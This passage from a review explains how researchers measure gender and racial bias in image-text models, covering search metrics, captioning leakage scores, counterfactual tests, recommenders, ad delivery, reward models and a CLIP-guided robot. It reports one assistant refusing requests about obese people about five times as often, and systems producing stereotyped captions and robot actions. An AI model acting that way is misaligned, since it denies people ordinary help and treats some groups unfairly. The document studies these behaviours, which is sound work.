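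The number of groups grows quickly as an auditor adds traits. Two genders, seven races and three age bands make 42 groups, so a page of 50 results has room for about one person from each. MPR also depends on the reference population, and the researchers warn that any bias in that population will carry over to the results. In their experiments, they built a reference for each query from the 10,000 FairFace portraits most similar to it. If CLIP scores portraits of men as more similar to "engineer", that reference will contain too many men, and the measure will understate the skew.

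### Which reference share to use

All of these measures except Bias@K need a reference share, and Bias@K in effect assumes an equal one. Researchers disagree about what the reference share should be. Geyik and colleagues allow it to be based on a population, a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment.

Wang and colleagues expect a neutral query to return men and women in about equal numbers. This standard is easy to apply because the auditor needs no information about the collection or the profession. Ali and colleagues also defend it by pointing to the effect of role models. If recruitment material repeatedly shows scientists of one kind, other people may conclude that science is not for them, even if the pictures accurately reflect the profession. Equal shares become harder to defend as the number of groups grows, because they depend on how finely the auditor divides people and require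 a group that makes up 2% of the population to appear as often as one that makes up 60%.

Each group's share of the pool is a better baseline for testing a model, because it separates the model's effect on the results from the make-up of the collection. It also suits searches that affect the people shown. If a recruiter searches profile pictures, a qualified woman should be as likely to appear as a qualified man, whatever the proportion of women in the collection. The pool should contain only pictures that fit the query. If a collection is half female but nearly all its photographs of pilots show men, an accurate search for "pilot" will return mostly men, and would seem biased if compared with the whole collection.

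Lazzaro and colleagues object that outsiders rarely know what a collection contains, and that a search tool should treat people fairly even when its collection is skewed. A company auditing its own tool can overcome the first problem by labelling a sample of the collection. The second objection is more serious, because a company that chose a skewed collection could pass the test by returning results with the same skew.

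Matching results to workforce shares suits users who treat search results as information about the world. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that image results change people's estimates of how many women and men work in an occupation, so results that match employment figures would at least not mislead them. But these figures differ between countries, reflect past discrimination, and don't exist for queries such as "a smart person".

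The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same page of results. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", while 28% of US chief executives were women. The table shows how that list scores against three references. The share of women in the image pool is hypothetical, because the study compared the results with employment figures, not with the pictures available to Google.

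| Reference | Expected share of women | Women's skew | MaxSkew | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −1.61 | 0.59 | Men |
| Workforce | 28% | −1.03 | 0.22 | Men |
| Pool of CEO pictures (hypothetical) | 5% | +0.69 | 0.69 | Women |

The list favours men when compared with equal shares or the workforce, but favours women when compared with a pool in which only 5% of the CEO pictures show women. The comparison with the pool also gives the highest MaxSkew of the three. No ranking of such a pool could match all three references at once, so a MaxSkew score means little unless the auditor also states the reference share and the number of results from each group.

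## Experiments on captioning and visual question answering

An image search tool compares the encoder's output directly with a phrase, but a captioning or visual question answering system passes that output through at least two more components before the user sees a result. A stereotype in the caption or answer can therefore come from the encoder or from any later component, and one that is present in the encoder may never reach the user.

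### From the encoder to a sentence

Most current systems follow the design of LLaVA, in which a small connector, or projector, links the image encoder to a language model. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, and the connector converts these lists into input that the language model processes as part of its prompt. The language model then writes the answer one word at a time. Developers usually train the connector first on captioned images and then on questions and answers about images.

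If the system calls a woman in hospital scrubs a nurse, the encoder may have represented her much like the training images captioned "nurse". The connector may have lost a detail, such as a badge, that would have shown her job. The language model may have learned from text alone that women in hospitals are nurses, or the people who wrote the training captions may have guessed "nurse" themselves.

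### Measuring leaked gender with LIC

Early tests of captioners counted how often they got a person's gender wrong and ignored the rest of the caption. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) proposed LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), a measure that covers the whole caption. If captions describe women and men alike, nobody should be able to guess the person's gender once the gender words are hidden.

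The test starts with human and machine captions for the same photographs, half of them of women. It replaces every gender word with a blank, so that a caption might read "a ___ in a white dress holding an umbrella". In the human captions it also blanks out words that the captioner never uses, because people's richer vocabulary would otherwise give the human captions an unfair number of clues. It then trains one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the machine captions. Each classifier earns its confidence, $s$, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one:

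$$\text{LIC}_M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(\hat y_i)\,\mathbb{1}[f(\hat y_i)=a_i],\qquad \text{LIC}=\text{LIC}_M-\text{LIC}_D$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is a machine caption, $f$ is the classifier's guess, $a_i$ is the person's labelled gender, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. $\text{LIC}_D$ is the same average for the human captions. A classifier with no clues to gender would be right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives 0.25, or 25 on the paper's scale.

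In tests of nine captioning models, human captions scored about 39 and machine captions between 43 and 51. LIC, the machine score minus the human score, was positive for every model, ranging from 3.7 to 11.8. But the human captions were about 14 points above neutral, so they accounted for most of the leakage. Some of the leakage also comes from accurate description, since more men than women wear ties. Subtracting the human score partly corrects for this, because people were describing the same pictures.

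The highest LIC score came from a captioner with an added "equalizer", which makes it base gender words on the person rather than the surroundings. The equalizer cut gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, because the captioner used more words that typically go with the gender it had chosen. A developer who checked only the gender words would have missed this increase.

LIC also depends on the sentence encoder inside the classifier. NIC, one of the oldest captioners in the test, scored 3.7 with one encoder and 1.9 with another, which means it amplified the bias in the human captions, but −0.8 with a third, which means it slightly reduced that bias. The same models had the highest and lowest scores with all three encoders, so LIC is better at ranking very different captioners than at showing whether a particular one amplifies bias.

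### DBAC and the direction of the effect

If a captioner writes "a woman is holding a knife", LIC cannot show whether it saw a woman and added a knife, or saw a knife and assumed a woman. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, designed DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning) to separate the two. For the effect of gender on objects, a classifier guesses gender from captions with the gender words hidden. For the effect of objects on gender, it guesses the object from captions with the object hidden. In the first case the bias of a set of captions is

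$$\omega=Q\cdot\frac{P(t)}{P(a)},\qquad \text{DBAC}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

where $Q$ is the classifier's accuracy, $P(t)$ is how often the captions mention the object, and $P(a)$ is the share of images showing that gender. The subscripts $M$ and $H$ stand for machine and human captions. DBAC runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the captioner has strengthened the bias.

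To check the object-to-gender score, Nair and colleagues gradually covered the people in the photographs, so that the captioning model BLIP had to infer gender from the surroundings. The score rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.33, while LIC moved up and down and ended near zero.

They then tested 13 captioners. All 13 had a weaker gender-to-object bias than the human captions, but eight had a stronger object-to-gender bias, so the more common fault was inferring a person's gender from an object. Those eight were among the ten captioners trained on these human captions. The other three were not, so comparing them with the captions doesn't measure amplification.

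The apparent improvement in the other direction is less certain, because mentioning fewer objects also lowers the score. Suppose men appear in half the images, human captions mention a guitar 10% of the time and machine captions 5%, and the classifier is right 70% of the time on both. Then $\omega_H$ is 0.14, $\omega_M$ is 0.07 and DBAC is −0.33. The captioner appears to have reduced the bias substantially, although the classifier identifies gender from its captions exactly as often as from the human ones.

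### Does a biased encoder make a biased captioner?

If encoder bias carried over into captions, developers could reduce bias in the captions by choosing a less biased encoder. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether it carries over, starting with 29 CLIP models that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training.

They first tested whether a model's bias is the same for every kind of picture. Using 4,614 web photographs of people, they measured how much each model's success at retrieving the right caption varied between groups. They then clustered the photographs by their embeddings and found five kinds of picture that each formed a cluster in every model. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the 29 models' bias rankings on each kind and on the whole collection.

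| Kind of picture | Ranking by gender bias | Ranking by skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the results for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of these changes in rank may be noise, because a subset could contain as few as 100 images. Even so, a company that picks an encoder by its overall score has little assurance that the encoder is the least biased one for sports photographs.

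For the main experiment, Ramos and colleagues chose ten of the 29 models, with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They built an assistant from each by training only the connector between the frozen encoder and the frozen language model, using the same data every time, so only the encoder differed. They measured bias in the encoders by retrieval accuracy and MaxSkew, and bias in the assistants by LIC, a similar measure for answers, and gaps between groups in the quality of captions and answers.

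Combining these measures with the available group labels gave 28 correlations, most of them weak and none statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 ($p=0.06$), between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the assistant, which are different attributes. An encoder that performed better on one gender or skin tone did not reliably produce an assistant that performed better on the same group.

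This is good evidence against using an encoder's bias score to predict a captioner's, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time.

Ramos and colleagues think the link disappears because every connector learns to produce output that the same frozen language model can use, which makes the encoders' differences fade. To test this, they calculated each model's similarity scores for every pair of photographs and compared the scores across models. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before the connector to 0.994 after it.

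The rise fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. Two unrelated lists that both average 0.5 have a cosine similarity of 0.94 if their standard deviation is 0.125, and 0.99 if it is 0.04. The connectors might therefore have narrowed the range of similarities in each list without making the models agree. An ordinary correlation between the lists would settle the question.

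Even if the encoders do converge, they may converge on a stereotype. All ten could link nursing with women and pass that link on to the assistants, and the correlations would still be near zero, because the correlations measure only the effect of differences between encoders.

These results are consistent with the strong link that Ghate and colleagues found in image search. Ghate and colleagues compared portraits within one model, and the search used that model's embeddings unchanged. Ramos and colleagues compared different models, after a trained connector and a language model had transformed the encoder's output. A test of the encoder can therefore replace part of the audit of a search tool, but auditing a captioning tool requires testing the captions it produces.

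### Changing only the person in the picture

The most direct test of a finished system is to show it two pictures that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender and compare what it writes. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to make four versions of each of 50 scenes, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They asked four assistants to choose between two descriptions that fitted the scene equally well. An unbiased assistant could decline to choose, or rely on other clues and give the same answer for all four people.

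All four assistants chose male-dominated occupations significantly more often for men. They tended to label men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. Three rated White people as higher in status, though the difference was significant for only two. When the assistants chose between a criminal and an innocent explanation, such as burglar or home-owner, their answers did not differ significantly by race.

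Open-ended questions about the same crime-related scenes gave different results. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, the words most typical of the Black man included crime or prison terms in all four assistants' answers. Three assistants used such terms for the White man, and none did for the White woman, whom one described as a hard worker. These are examples from ten scenes, and in another scene one assistant treated only the White man as a criminal. Still, they show that a multiple-choice test can miss a stereotype that appears in open-ended answers.

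In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), Howard, Fraser and colleagues applied the same idea to 171,000 generated images and more than 57 million answers. The images came from *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), which used a generator to change a person's race, gender or build while keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. For each set of matching images, Howard and colleagues subtracted the lowest toxicity score of any answer from the highest.

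The average gap was usually small, but the gap was much larger in the worst tenth of cases. When asked for five keywords describing a person, one version of LLaVA had an average gap of 0.21 across images varying in build and gender, and a gap of at least 0.42 in the worst tenth. Part of any such gap is due to chance, because random variation in an assistant's wording will produce a highest and a lowest score even for identical pictures.

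Some groups received the most toxic answers more often than chance would explain. Images of Black people accounted for 40 to 50% of these answers in the comparison of race and gender, although they made up only about 17% of the images. Images of obese people accounted for 60 to 80% in the comparison of build and gender. The toxicity classifier, which Howard and colleagues acknowledge may be biased against text about some groups, may have contributed to these disparities. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced less toxic text, but refused 4 to 6% of requests about obese people, roughly five times its rate for others.

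Flattering words were also unevenly distributed. In a companion study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024), White men made up 8% of the images but received the most words about competence in 29% of the sets. But when Howard and colleagues asked for numerical ratings of job performance, most groups scored about the same, with lower scores mainly for obese people. An audit based only on ratings would have missed most of these differences.

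Critics of the method argue that race and gender shape a person's whole life, so nobody can change one and keep everything else the same. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they are changing an image, not a person. That reply is sound for a test of how a system reacts to visible cues, but the image generator may still depict a "Black man" as a stereotype. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reduces this problem by editing only the face in a real photograph and keeping the clothes, pose and expression. Wider edits are harder to control. In *GeoBiaset* (2026), which puts 28 different people into the same scene, the background can change along with the person.

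*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open assistants on 5,000 real, unedited photographs, after removing those that revealed a person's job. It asked whether each person had a certain trait or skill, or would suit a certain job, and allowed "unsure" as an answer. The assistants seldom chose "unsure", even for traits such as loyalty that a photograph cannot show. They linked men with "lead" and "work under pressure", but also with "moody" and "arrogant". Their links between gender and occupation followed gender imbalances in the US labour market. The negative traits linked with men are consistent with the LAION-400M audit, in which captions about men were more often negative. Differences in clothing or expression could explain some of the gaps, because the women and men were not matched pairs.

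### Which component is responsible?

Hirota and colleagues tried to locate the source of the bias by hiding parts of the image. For OSCAR, the most accurate captioner they tested, the leakage score was 48.5 with the full image and 39.0 with both the person and the most gender-linked object hidden. Since 39.0 is still far above 25, the score for an unbiased model, they concluded that the language model produces much of the bias.

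That conclusion goes too far. A language model that received no information about gender could not write captions that reveal it, however sexist its training text. If it described everyone as a nurse, the classifier could not predict gender from the captions. The remaining clues must have come from the picture, perhaps from the room or the shape of the covered area, though the language model may have amplified them.

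Comparisons between language models are more convincing. Howard and colleagues gave the underlying language models a written description in place of each picture, and the resulting toxicity gaps correlated with those of the full assistants at 0.50 to 0.77. Most assistants had larger gaps than their language models, so adding images generally widened the gaps. Among the LLaVA-1.6 assistants in the 22-model study, the two built on the language model Vicuna were among the least biased on occupations, while a version built on Mistral showed significant gaps for 72% of them.

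*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) instead places the origin of the bias in the image encoder. It measured how strongly an assistant's internal representations leaned female or male, and found different patterns for pictures of occupations and for the occupations' names alone. The patterns were present before the assistant was trained to follow instructions, so that training is unlikely to be the origin. The difference between pictures and names is weaker evidence for the image encoder, because a picture of a florist's shop also contains colours and objects that the word "florist" does not. The study found that pink, for example, shifted the representation towards female.

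These results are compatible if the encoder supplies gender cues and the language model determines how they affect the output. Replacing either part could then change the result, so a company that updates only the language model still needs to repeat the audit.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few sample pictures and captions in the prompt to show an assistant the style they want. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested how these examples affect six assistants, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

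Without examples, the assistants' rates of gender errors in captions differed by less than two percentage points between women and men. The same assistants did much worse when they had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a phrase such as "the doctor and his/her patient". One assistant's error rate was 45 points higher for women, and another's was 36 points higher for men. A good result on captions is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on pronouns.

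Examples showing only one gender pushed the assistants towards that gender. On a related pronoun test, MiniCPM's error rate went from 28 points higher for women to 27 points higher for men with eight examples of women in its prompt. The shifts were only a few points in captions and negligible in answers to general questions about images. Using CLIP to pick the examples most similar to each new picture did not help, because two-thirds of the available examples showed men. Standard scores for caption quality barely changed, so routine quality checks would not reveal the problem. An auditor has to test the assistant with the prompt the product will use.

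### Should descriptions state gender or race?

Blind people use captioners to learn what is in a picture, which raises the question of whether a description should say "a Black woman", "a woman" or "a person". The argument for naming gender and race is that blind users should get the same information as sighted people, who see someone's apparent gender and race at a glance. In a photograph of a civil-rights march or an all-male board, these details may be the point of the picture. Fraser and Kiritchenko, writing about generated stories, also cite the criticism that ignoring race can hide discrimination.

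The case against stating gender in captions is that no one can tell from a picture how a person identifies, and a blind user cannot check the caption against the picture. If the caption is wrong, the user may refer to a colleague by the wrong pronoun. Xiang and colleagues found few gender errors in captions by recent assistants, which weakens this objection for clear photographs of one person. But their labels allowed only male and female, so the study did not measure errors for people who are neither.

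Xiang and colleagues count a caption that says "person" as correct, so a captioner that never mentioned gender would get a perfect score while telling the user less. They therefore also report how often each assistant reveals gender. Neutral wording also does not remove stereotypes, since LIC detects gender in captions even when every gender word is hidden.

Fraser and Kiritchenko found that the four assistants they studied often described Black people as Black or African-American but did not describe White people as White. This practice is the hardest to defend, because someone relying on the descriptions would have to assume that everyone else is White. Under a more consistent policy, the captioner would describe visible features such as skin tone, hair and clothing for everyone, use a person's own description where one exists, and give apparent gender or race when the user asks. A company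 can test whether its captioner follows the chosen policy equally for all groups by counting how often descriptions of each group mention race or gender.

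## Recommendation and other systems in use

Stereotypes are harder for users to notice in recommendations than in search results. Someone who searches for "doctor" can compare the results with the query, but a recommender chooses items without a query, so a skewed selection looks like a guess about the user's taste. Developers also use contrastive models for tasks that users never see, such as grading generated pictures and helping robots find objects.

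### How a recommender uses image embeddings

An image-based recommender gives each item an embedding, builds another for the user from the items they have looked at, and shows the items whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Some systems average the embeddings in the user's history, while others feed the history to a trained model.

Dzhoha, Mirylenka and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings*, describe a live system at Zalando, a European online fashion shop, that averages. It uses a version of CLIP that the company adapted with data on what customers browse and search for. A video's embedding is the average of the CLIP embeddings of frames taken at regular intervals. A user's embedding is a weighted average over products:

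$$e_u=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,E(s_k)}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{-\lambda(t_{\text{now}}-t_k)}$$

Here $E(s_k)$ is the combined embedding of product $s_k$'s photographs and text, $t_k$ is when the user interacted with the product, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly old interactions lose weight. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per day, a jacket viewed today would have a weight of 1 and a dress viewed a week ago about 0.5, so the jacket would make up two-thirds of the profile. New users start with a profile based on popular products.

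The system scores a video by the dot product of the user's embedding and the video's. The user's embedding is an average over the products in their history, and the video's is an average over its sampled frames, so the score is the average dot product across all pairs of product and frame. Any association CLIP makes between a product and a kind of person therefore directly affects the score. Suppose two hiking videos differ only in that a man presents one and a woman the other, and that CLIP places hiking boots slightly closer to men. Each pair of boots in the user's history then adds slightly more to the score of the man's video than to the woman's. Averaging tends to cancel out accidental differences between product photographs, but not an association they all share.

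A stereotype could also affect which topics the user sees. If the encoder places baby clothes close to pictures of housework, a customer shopping for a newborn might get more videos about cleaning and fewer about running.

Nobody has shown that Zalando's system does either of these things. The "bias" in the paper's full title refers to position and duration, not stereotypes. Position bias means people are more likely to watch whatever appears first, and duration bias means a model trained on watch time favours short videos because people finish them more easily. In a live test, the CLIP-based system increased by 50% the number of videos that users watched at least halfway. It also favoured short and popular videos much less than a conventional model did. Dzhoha and colleagues give no results by gender, skin tone or any other social group.

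Qwen 2.5-VL, an AI model that can interpret images, also rated how well the recommended videos suited each user's 12 most recent items of interest. That check could miss a stereotype that Qwen shares with CLIP, because Qwen would rate the stereotyped choice as relevant.

### What recommenders learn about their users

There is little direct evidence about stereotypes in image-based recommenders. The closest studies test whether a recommender's embeddings reveal its users' gender, not how the recommender treats the people in the pictures.

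In *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess users' gender from embeddings in five recommenders that combine images, text and sound. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 using the recommenders' learned user embeddings.

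The researchers also averaged the embeddings of the items each user had chosen, which is close to what Zalando does. Guessing gender from these averages gave an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.65 for films, but 0.75 to 0.78 for MicroLens, a collection of short videos. Gender was also easier to guess when the classifier had more items, or more kinds of content about each item.

Their own method, FMMRec, is meant to remove this information. It reduced the AUC of the learned user embeddings to 0.52 on MovieLens and 0.56 on MicroLens. But compared with the recommender it modified, it found about 11% fewer of the items users went on to choose on MovieLens, and about 13% fewer on MicroLens.

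These figures don't transfer directly to CLIP, because the image encoder was ResNet50, an older network trained without captions. A high AUC also isn't a stereotype in itself, because if women and men choose different films on average, any accurate record of their choices will contain clues to gender. The risk is that the recommender treats an individual as typical of their group.

A study at Spotify found that a recommender can encode listeners' gender even when developers leave it out of the training data. Beattie, Corpus and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, adapted the two-group association test to a podcast recommender that used no images. They compared how close true-crime and sports podcasts were to female and male listeners in the model's embedding space. The effect size was 1.81 for the model trained with listeners'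 gender and 1.78 for the model trained without it.

Removing gender reduced the raw difference between the genres by about 22%, but the effect size barely changed, so the spread of the scores must have shrunk by almost as much. Removing gender would therefore look almost useless in a report that gave only the effect size, and fairly successful in one that gave only the raw difference.

A classifier could also guess a listener's gender from the average embedding of three podcasts in their history. It was right 83.2% of the time when the recommender had received gender as an input and 82.9% when it had not. Without gender as an input, the share of women misclassified fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men misclassified rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

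Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that gendered recommendations may suit many listeners, and ask when reinforcing a habit becomes harmful. One way to approach the question is to look at the recommendations given to people whose habits are not typical of their gender. A woman who listens mostly to sports podcasts should get sports recommendations as readily as a man with the same history.

### Which adverts people see

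Advertising platforms provide much stronger evidence that a picture of a person can change who sees an item, although outsiders don't know which models the platforms use. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses a target audience and the platform decides which of its members see the advert. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, explain that the platform holds an auction for each free space and gives every competing advert a total value:

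$$\text{Total value}=\text{advertiser's bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{advert quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the platform predicts a 3% chance that one user will click a job advert and a 2% chance that another will, while a rival advert with the same bid and quality has a 2.5% chance with both. The first user sees the job advert and the second does not, because of a small difference in predicted interest.

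*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports an early field experiment on Facebook's advert delivery system. The researchers bought adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics, aimed at the same adults with no targeting by gender. Facebook showed the bodybuilding advert to an audience that was over 75% male, and the cosmetics advert to one that was over 90% female. With a blank image and no text, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the image restored the skew.

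To find out whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours. The gender split reversed within an hour, although women and men clicked at about the same rates as before. The researchers then made stereotypically masculine and feminine photographs 98% transparent, so that users saw only white squares. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the masculine images and 45% male for the feminine ones, similar to the results for the visible versions. Since people could not see the images, software must have been analyzing them. The researchers could not determine how this software worked, but it was not CLIP, which OpenAI released two years later.

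Adverts for real job listings also reached very different audiences, even though the researchers targeted the same people with each. The audience for lumber jobs was over 90% male and over 70% White, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The adverts differed in their text and links as well as their images, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

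Kaplan and colleagues isolated the effect of the person pictured on who saw Facebook adverts. They spent more than $2,800 on adverts, first with stock photographs and then with computer-generated faces that kept features such as clothing and expression constant. Adverts with Black adults' faces went to an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for adverts with White adults' faces. In one pair of job adverts, changing the person shown reduced the White share of the audience from 56% to 29%.

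Facebook showed stock photographs of teenage girls mostly to men, and pictures of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, so it was not simply matching people with others like themselves. An audit that checked only whether each group was shown images of its own members would not detect these patterns.

Budget tools can add a further skew. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) tested adverts on Meta, Facebook's parent company, using versions of the same picture with lighter or darker skin. The table shows one set of four adverts. Each received a quarter of the budget unless budget optimisation was on, in which case Meta's software divided it.

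| Version | Likes per dollar, optimisation off | Share of spending, optimisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin, uncropped | 12.8 | 66.0% |
| Dark skin, uncropped | 10.5 | 14.8% |
| Dark skin, cropped | 8.1 | 2.4% |
| Light skin, cropped | 8.0 | 16.8% |

The versions with lighter skin received 83% of the money. Users' preferences can explain only some of this. The uncropped picture with lighter skin earned about 22% more likes per dollar than the darker one, but received more than four times the spending. The lighter cropped version received seven times the spending of the darker one, although the two earned almost the same number of likes per dollar. These numbers come from a single set of pictures and about $42 of optimised spending, so the exact split may not be typical.

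These experiments measure system bias on private platforms, where the skew could come from an image classifier, records of past clicks or both. None of them shows that a contrastive model caused it.

### Commercial image search and its viewers

In the laboratory search tests, researchers could inspect the model and the collection. With Google's image search, they can observe only the results, but they can test how those results affect people. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender associations were stronger in the images than in text from the same sources. In an experiment, people who searched Google for images of occupations expressed more gender bias afterwards than people who searched for written descriptions.

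Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* that Google searches for "person" returned a larger share of men in countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed volunteers image results for unfamiliar occupations. Those who saw mostly men were more likely to expect a man in the job and to favour men when choosing whom to hire.

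Both experiments support the claim that skewed results can influence beliefs, at least in the short term. They can't show how much of the skew comes from Google's ranking rather than the pictures available online, and they don't identify the model behind the ranking. The effect on viewers would also matter for a CLIP-based search tool, because people react to the pictures they see, however the software chose them.

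### CLIP as a judge of generated pictures

Developers often compare image generators by their average CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well each image matches its prompt. If CLIP associates doctors with men, a generator can score higher by producing fewer images of women for prompts about doctors.

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) measured this with pictures of medical professionals. For the prompt "doctor", pictures of men scored 0.02 higher on average than pictures of women. For "nurse", the same pictures of men scored 0.061 lower than those of women. Because the direction reverses with the prompt, picture quality alone cannot explain the differences. Clothing or equipment could still contribute, because the pictures were not matched pairs.

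For "doctor", a generator that drew only men would score 0.01 higher than one that drew equal numbers of women and men, which is half the gap between the scores for men and women. For "nurse", drawing only women would raise the score by about 0.03. Kuchlous and colleagues report that a generator that followed both stereotypes would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. A team that chose the highest-scoring generator could therefore select the more stereotyped one without looking at gender.

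They also work out how accurate a judge must be to prevent this. Suppose pictures of women and men fit the prompt equally well on average, and the judge's average error is at most $\alpha$ for each gender. Two generators can then differ in average score by at most $2\alpha$, whatever mix of women and men they produce. Checking the judge's error requires reliable human ratings for a sample of pictures of each gender, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

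Their proposed remedy compares each picture with a separate prompt for each group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", and keeps the highest score:

$$s(b,i)=\max_{\ell}\,s(a_\ell+b,\,i)$$

Here $b$ is the original prompt, $i$ is the picture and $a_\ell$ is a group term. Scores then stayed roughly constant as the gender ratio changed. This removes most of the reward for stereotyping but does not reward balance, so a generator that drew only men would score about as well as one with any other gender ratio. The developer also has to list the groups in advance. CLIP might still match women less closely with "female doctor" than men with "male doctor".

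Text embeddings can also skew generated pictures. Many image generators receive the prompt as an embedding, and if "nurse" lies very close to "female nurse", the generator has little basis for treating the two differently. Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small generator on equal numbers of pictures of women and men but gave it biased prompt embeddings. It still produced mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "philosopher", while pictures for "person" were split roughly evenly.

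### Reward models

Developers use these scores to change a generator's output as well as to grade it. A model used this way is called a reward model. Some developers use CLIP itself, while others use models such as HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software optimises a picture for such a score. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture. The researchers found noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the score, leaving the prompt and the generator unchanged. Raising a neutral measure of quality should improve the picture without changing who is in it.

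With CLIP as the reward model, 36.2% of the pictures of non-White people became pictures of White people, and more than 26% of the pictures of women became pictures of men. The share of pictures that changed from non-White to White people was 76.1% with ImageReward, which its developers trained on human ratings, and 89.2% with HPS. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. Lowering the reward instead of raising it generally left non-White people non-White, so the changes were not just a side effect of altering the noise.

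The figures for CLIP need particular caution because CLIP also assigned the race and gender labels. For each group, the researchers averaged CLIP's embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, then gave each generated picture the label of the closest average. Optimising a picture for CLIP's score could move its embedding towards the White average even if people saw a less clear change in the picture. Human labels for a sample of the pictures would show how often this happened.

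Optimising for another reward model, PickScore, sexualised women. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. PickScore also started from CLIP and learned from users' choices between pictures, so those choices may have contributed to the effect.

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in apparent race or gender. The largest gender gaps were for occupations, and they tended to follow US employment figures. Men scored higher for some jobs that mostly women do, but women did not score higher for jobs that mostly men do. The gaps were smaller when pictures included uniforms and workplaces than when they showed only faces, as one would expect from the contrastive loss.

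Developers use reward models to filter training data, fine-tune generators and choose the best of several pictures. The same preference can therefore influence a picture at several stages before a user sees it. The noise experiment isolates one of these steps and may optimize the score more strongly than choosing the best of a few pictures would.

### A robot that follows CLIP's associations

In a robot, a match between a word and a face can lead to a physical action. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published method that uses CLIP to help a robot find and move objects. They gave the robot objects with photographs of faces, varied the race and gender of the faces, and issued commands containing words linked to stereotypes. One command told the robot to pack the "criminal" block into a box.

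The robot's choices followed racial and gender stereotypes. As in zero-shot labelling, the system looked for the best match to "criminal". It should have left the blocks alone, because a face cannot show whether someone is a criminal.

The robot also handled faces unequally. In their summary of the results, Hundt and colleagues report that the four largest differences were between Black women and Asian, White, Latino and Black men, and highlight a gap of 7.1%. They give the example of a warehouse robot handling products with people on the packaging. If the robot fails more often on packages showing Black women, even when no one gives it an offensive command, workers must handle more of those packages by hand, and the products become more expensive to ship.

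Hundt and colleagues argue that developers should pause or withdraw robot-learning methods whose robots act out stereotypes until they can show the methods are safe and fair. They tested one research method in an artificial setting, so their error rates don't describe robots in general. The case for a pause is strongest for robots that accept free-form commands about people. It is weaker for a warehouse robot that identifies packages by barcode, because that robot doesn't need to compare faces with words.

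## Experiments that change the data or the model

Most of the tests described so far examined models as their developers released them. To find out what makes one model more stereotyped than another, researchers compare many models or retrain a model on altered data. They also modify finished models, which is the usual option for a company that can't afford to train its own.

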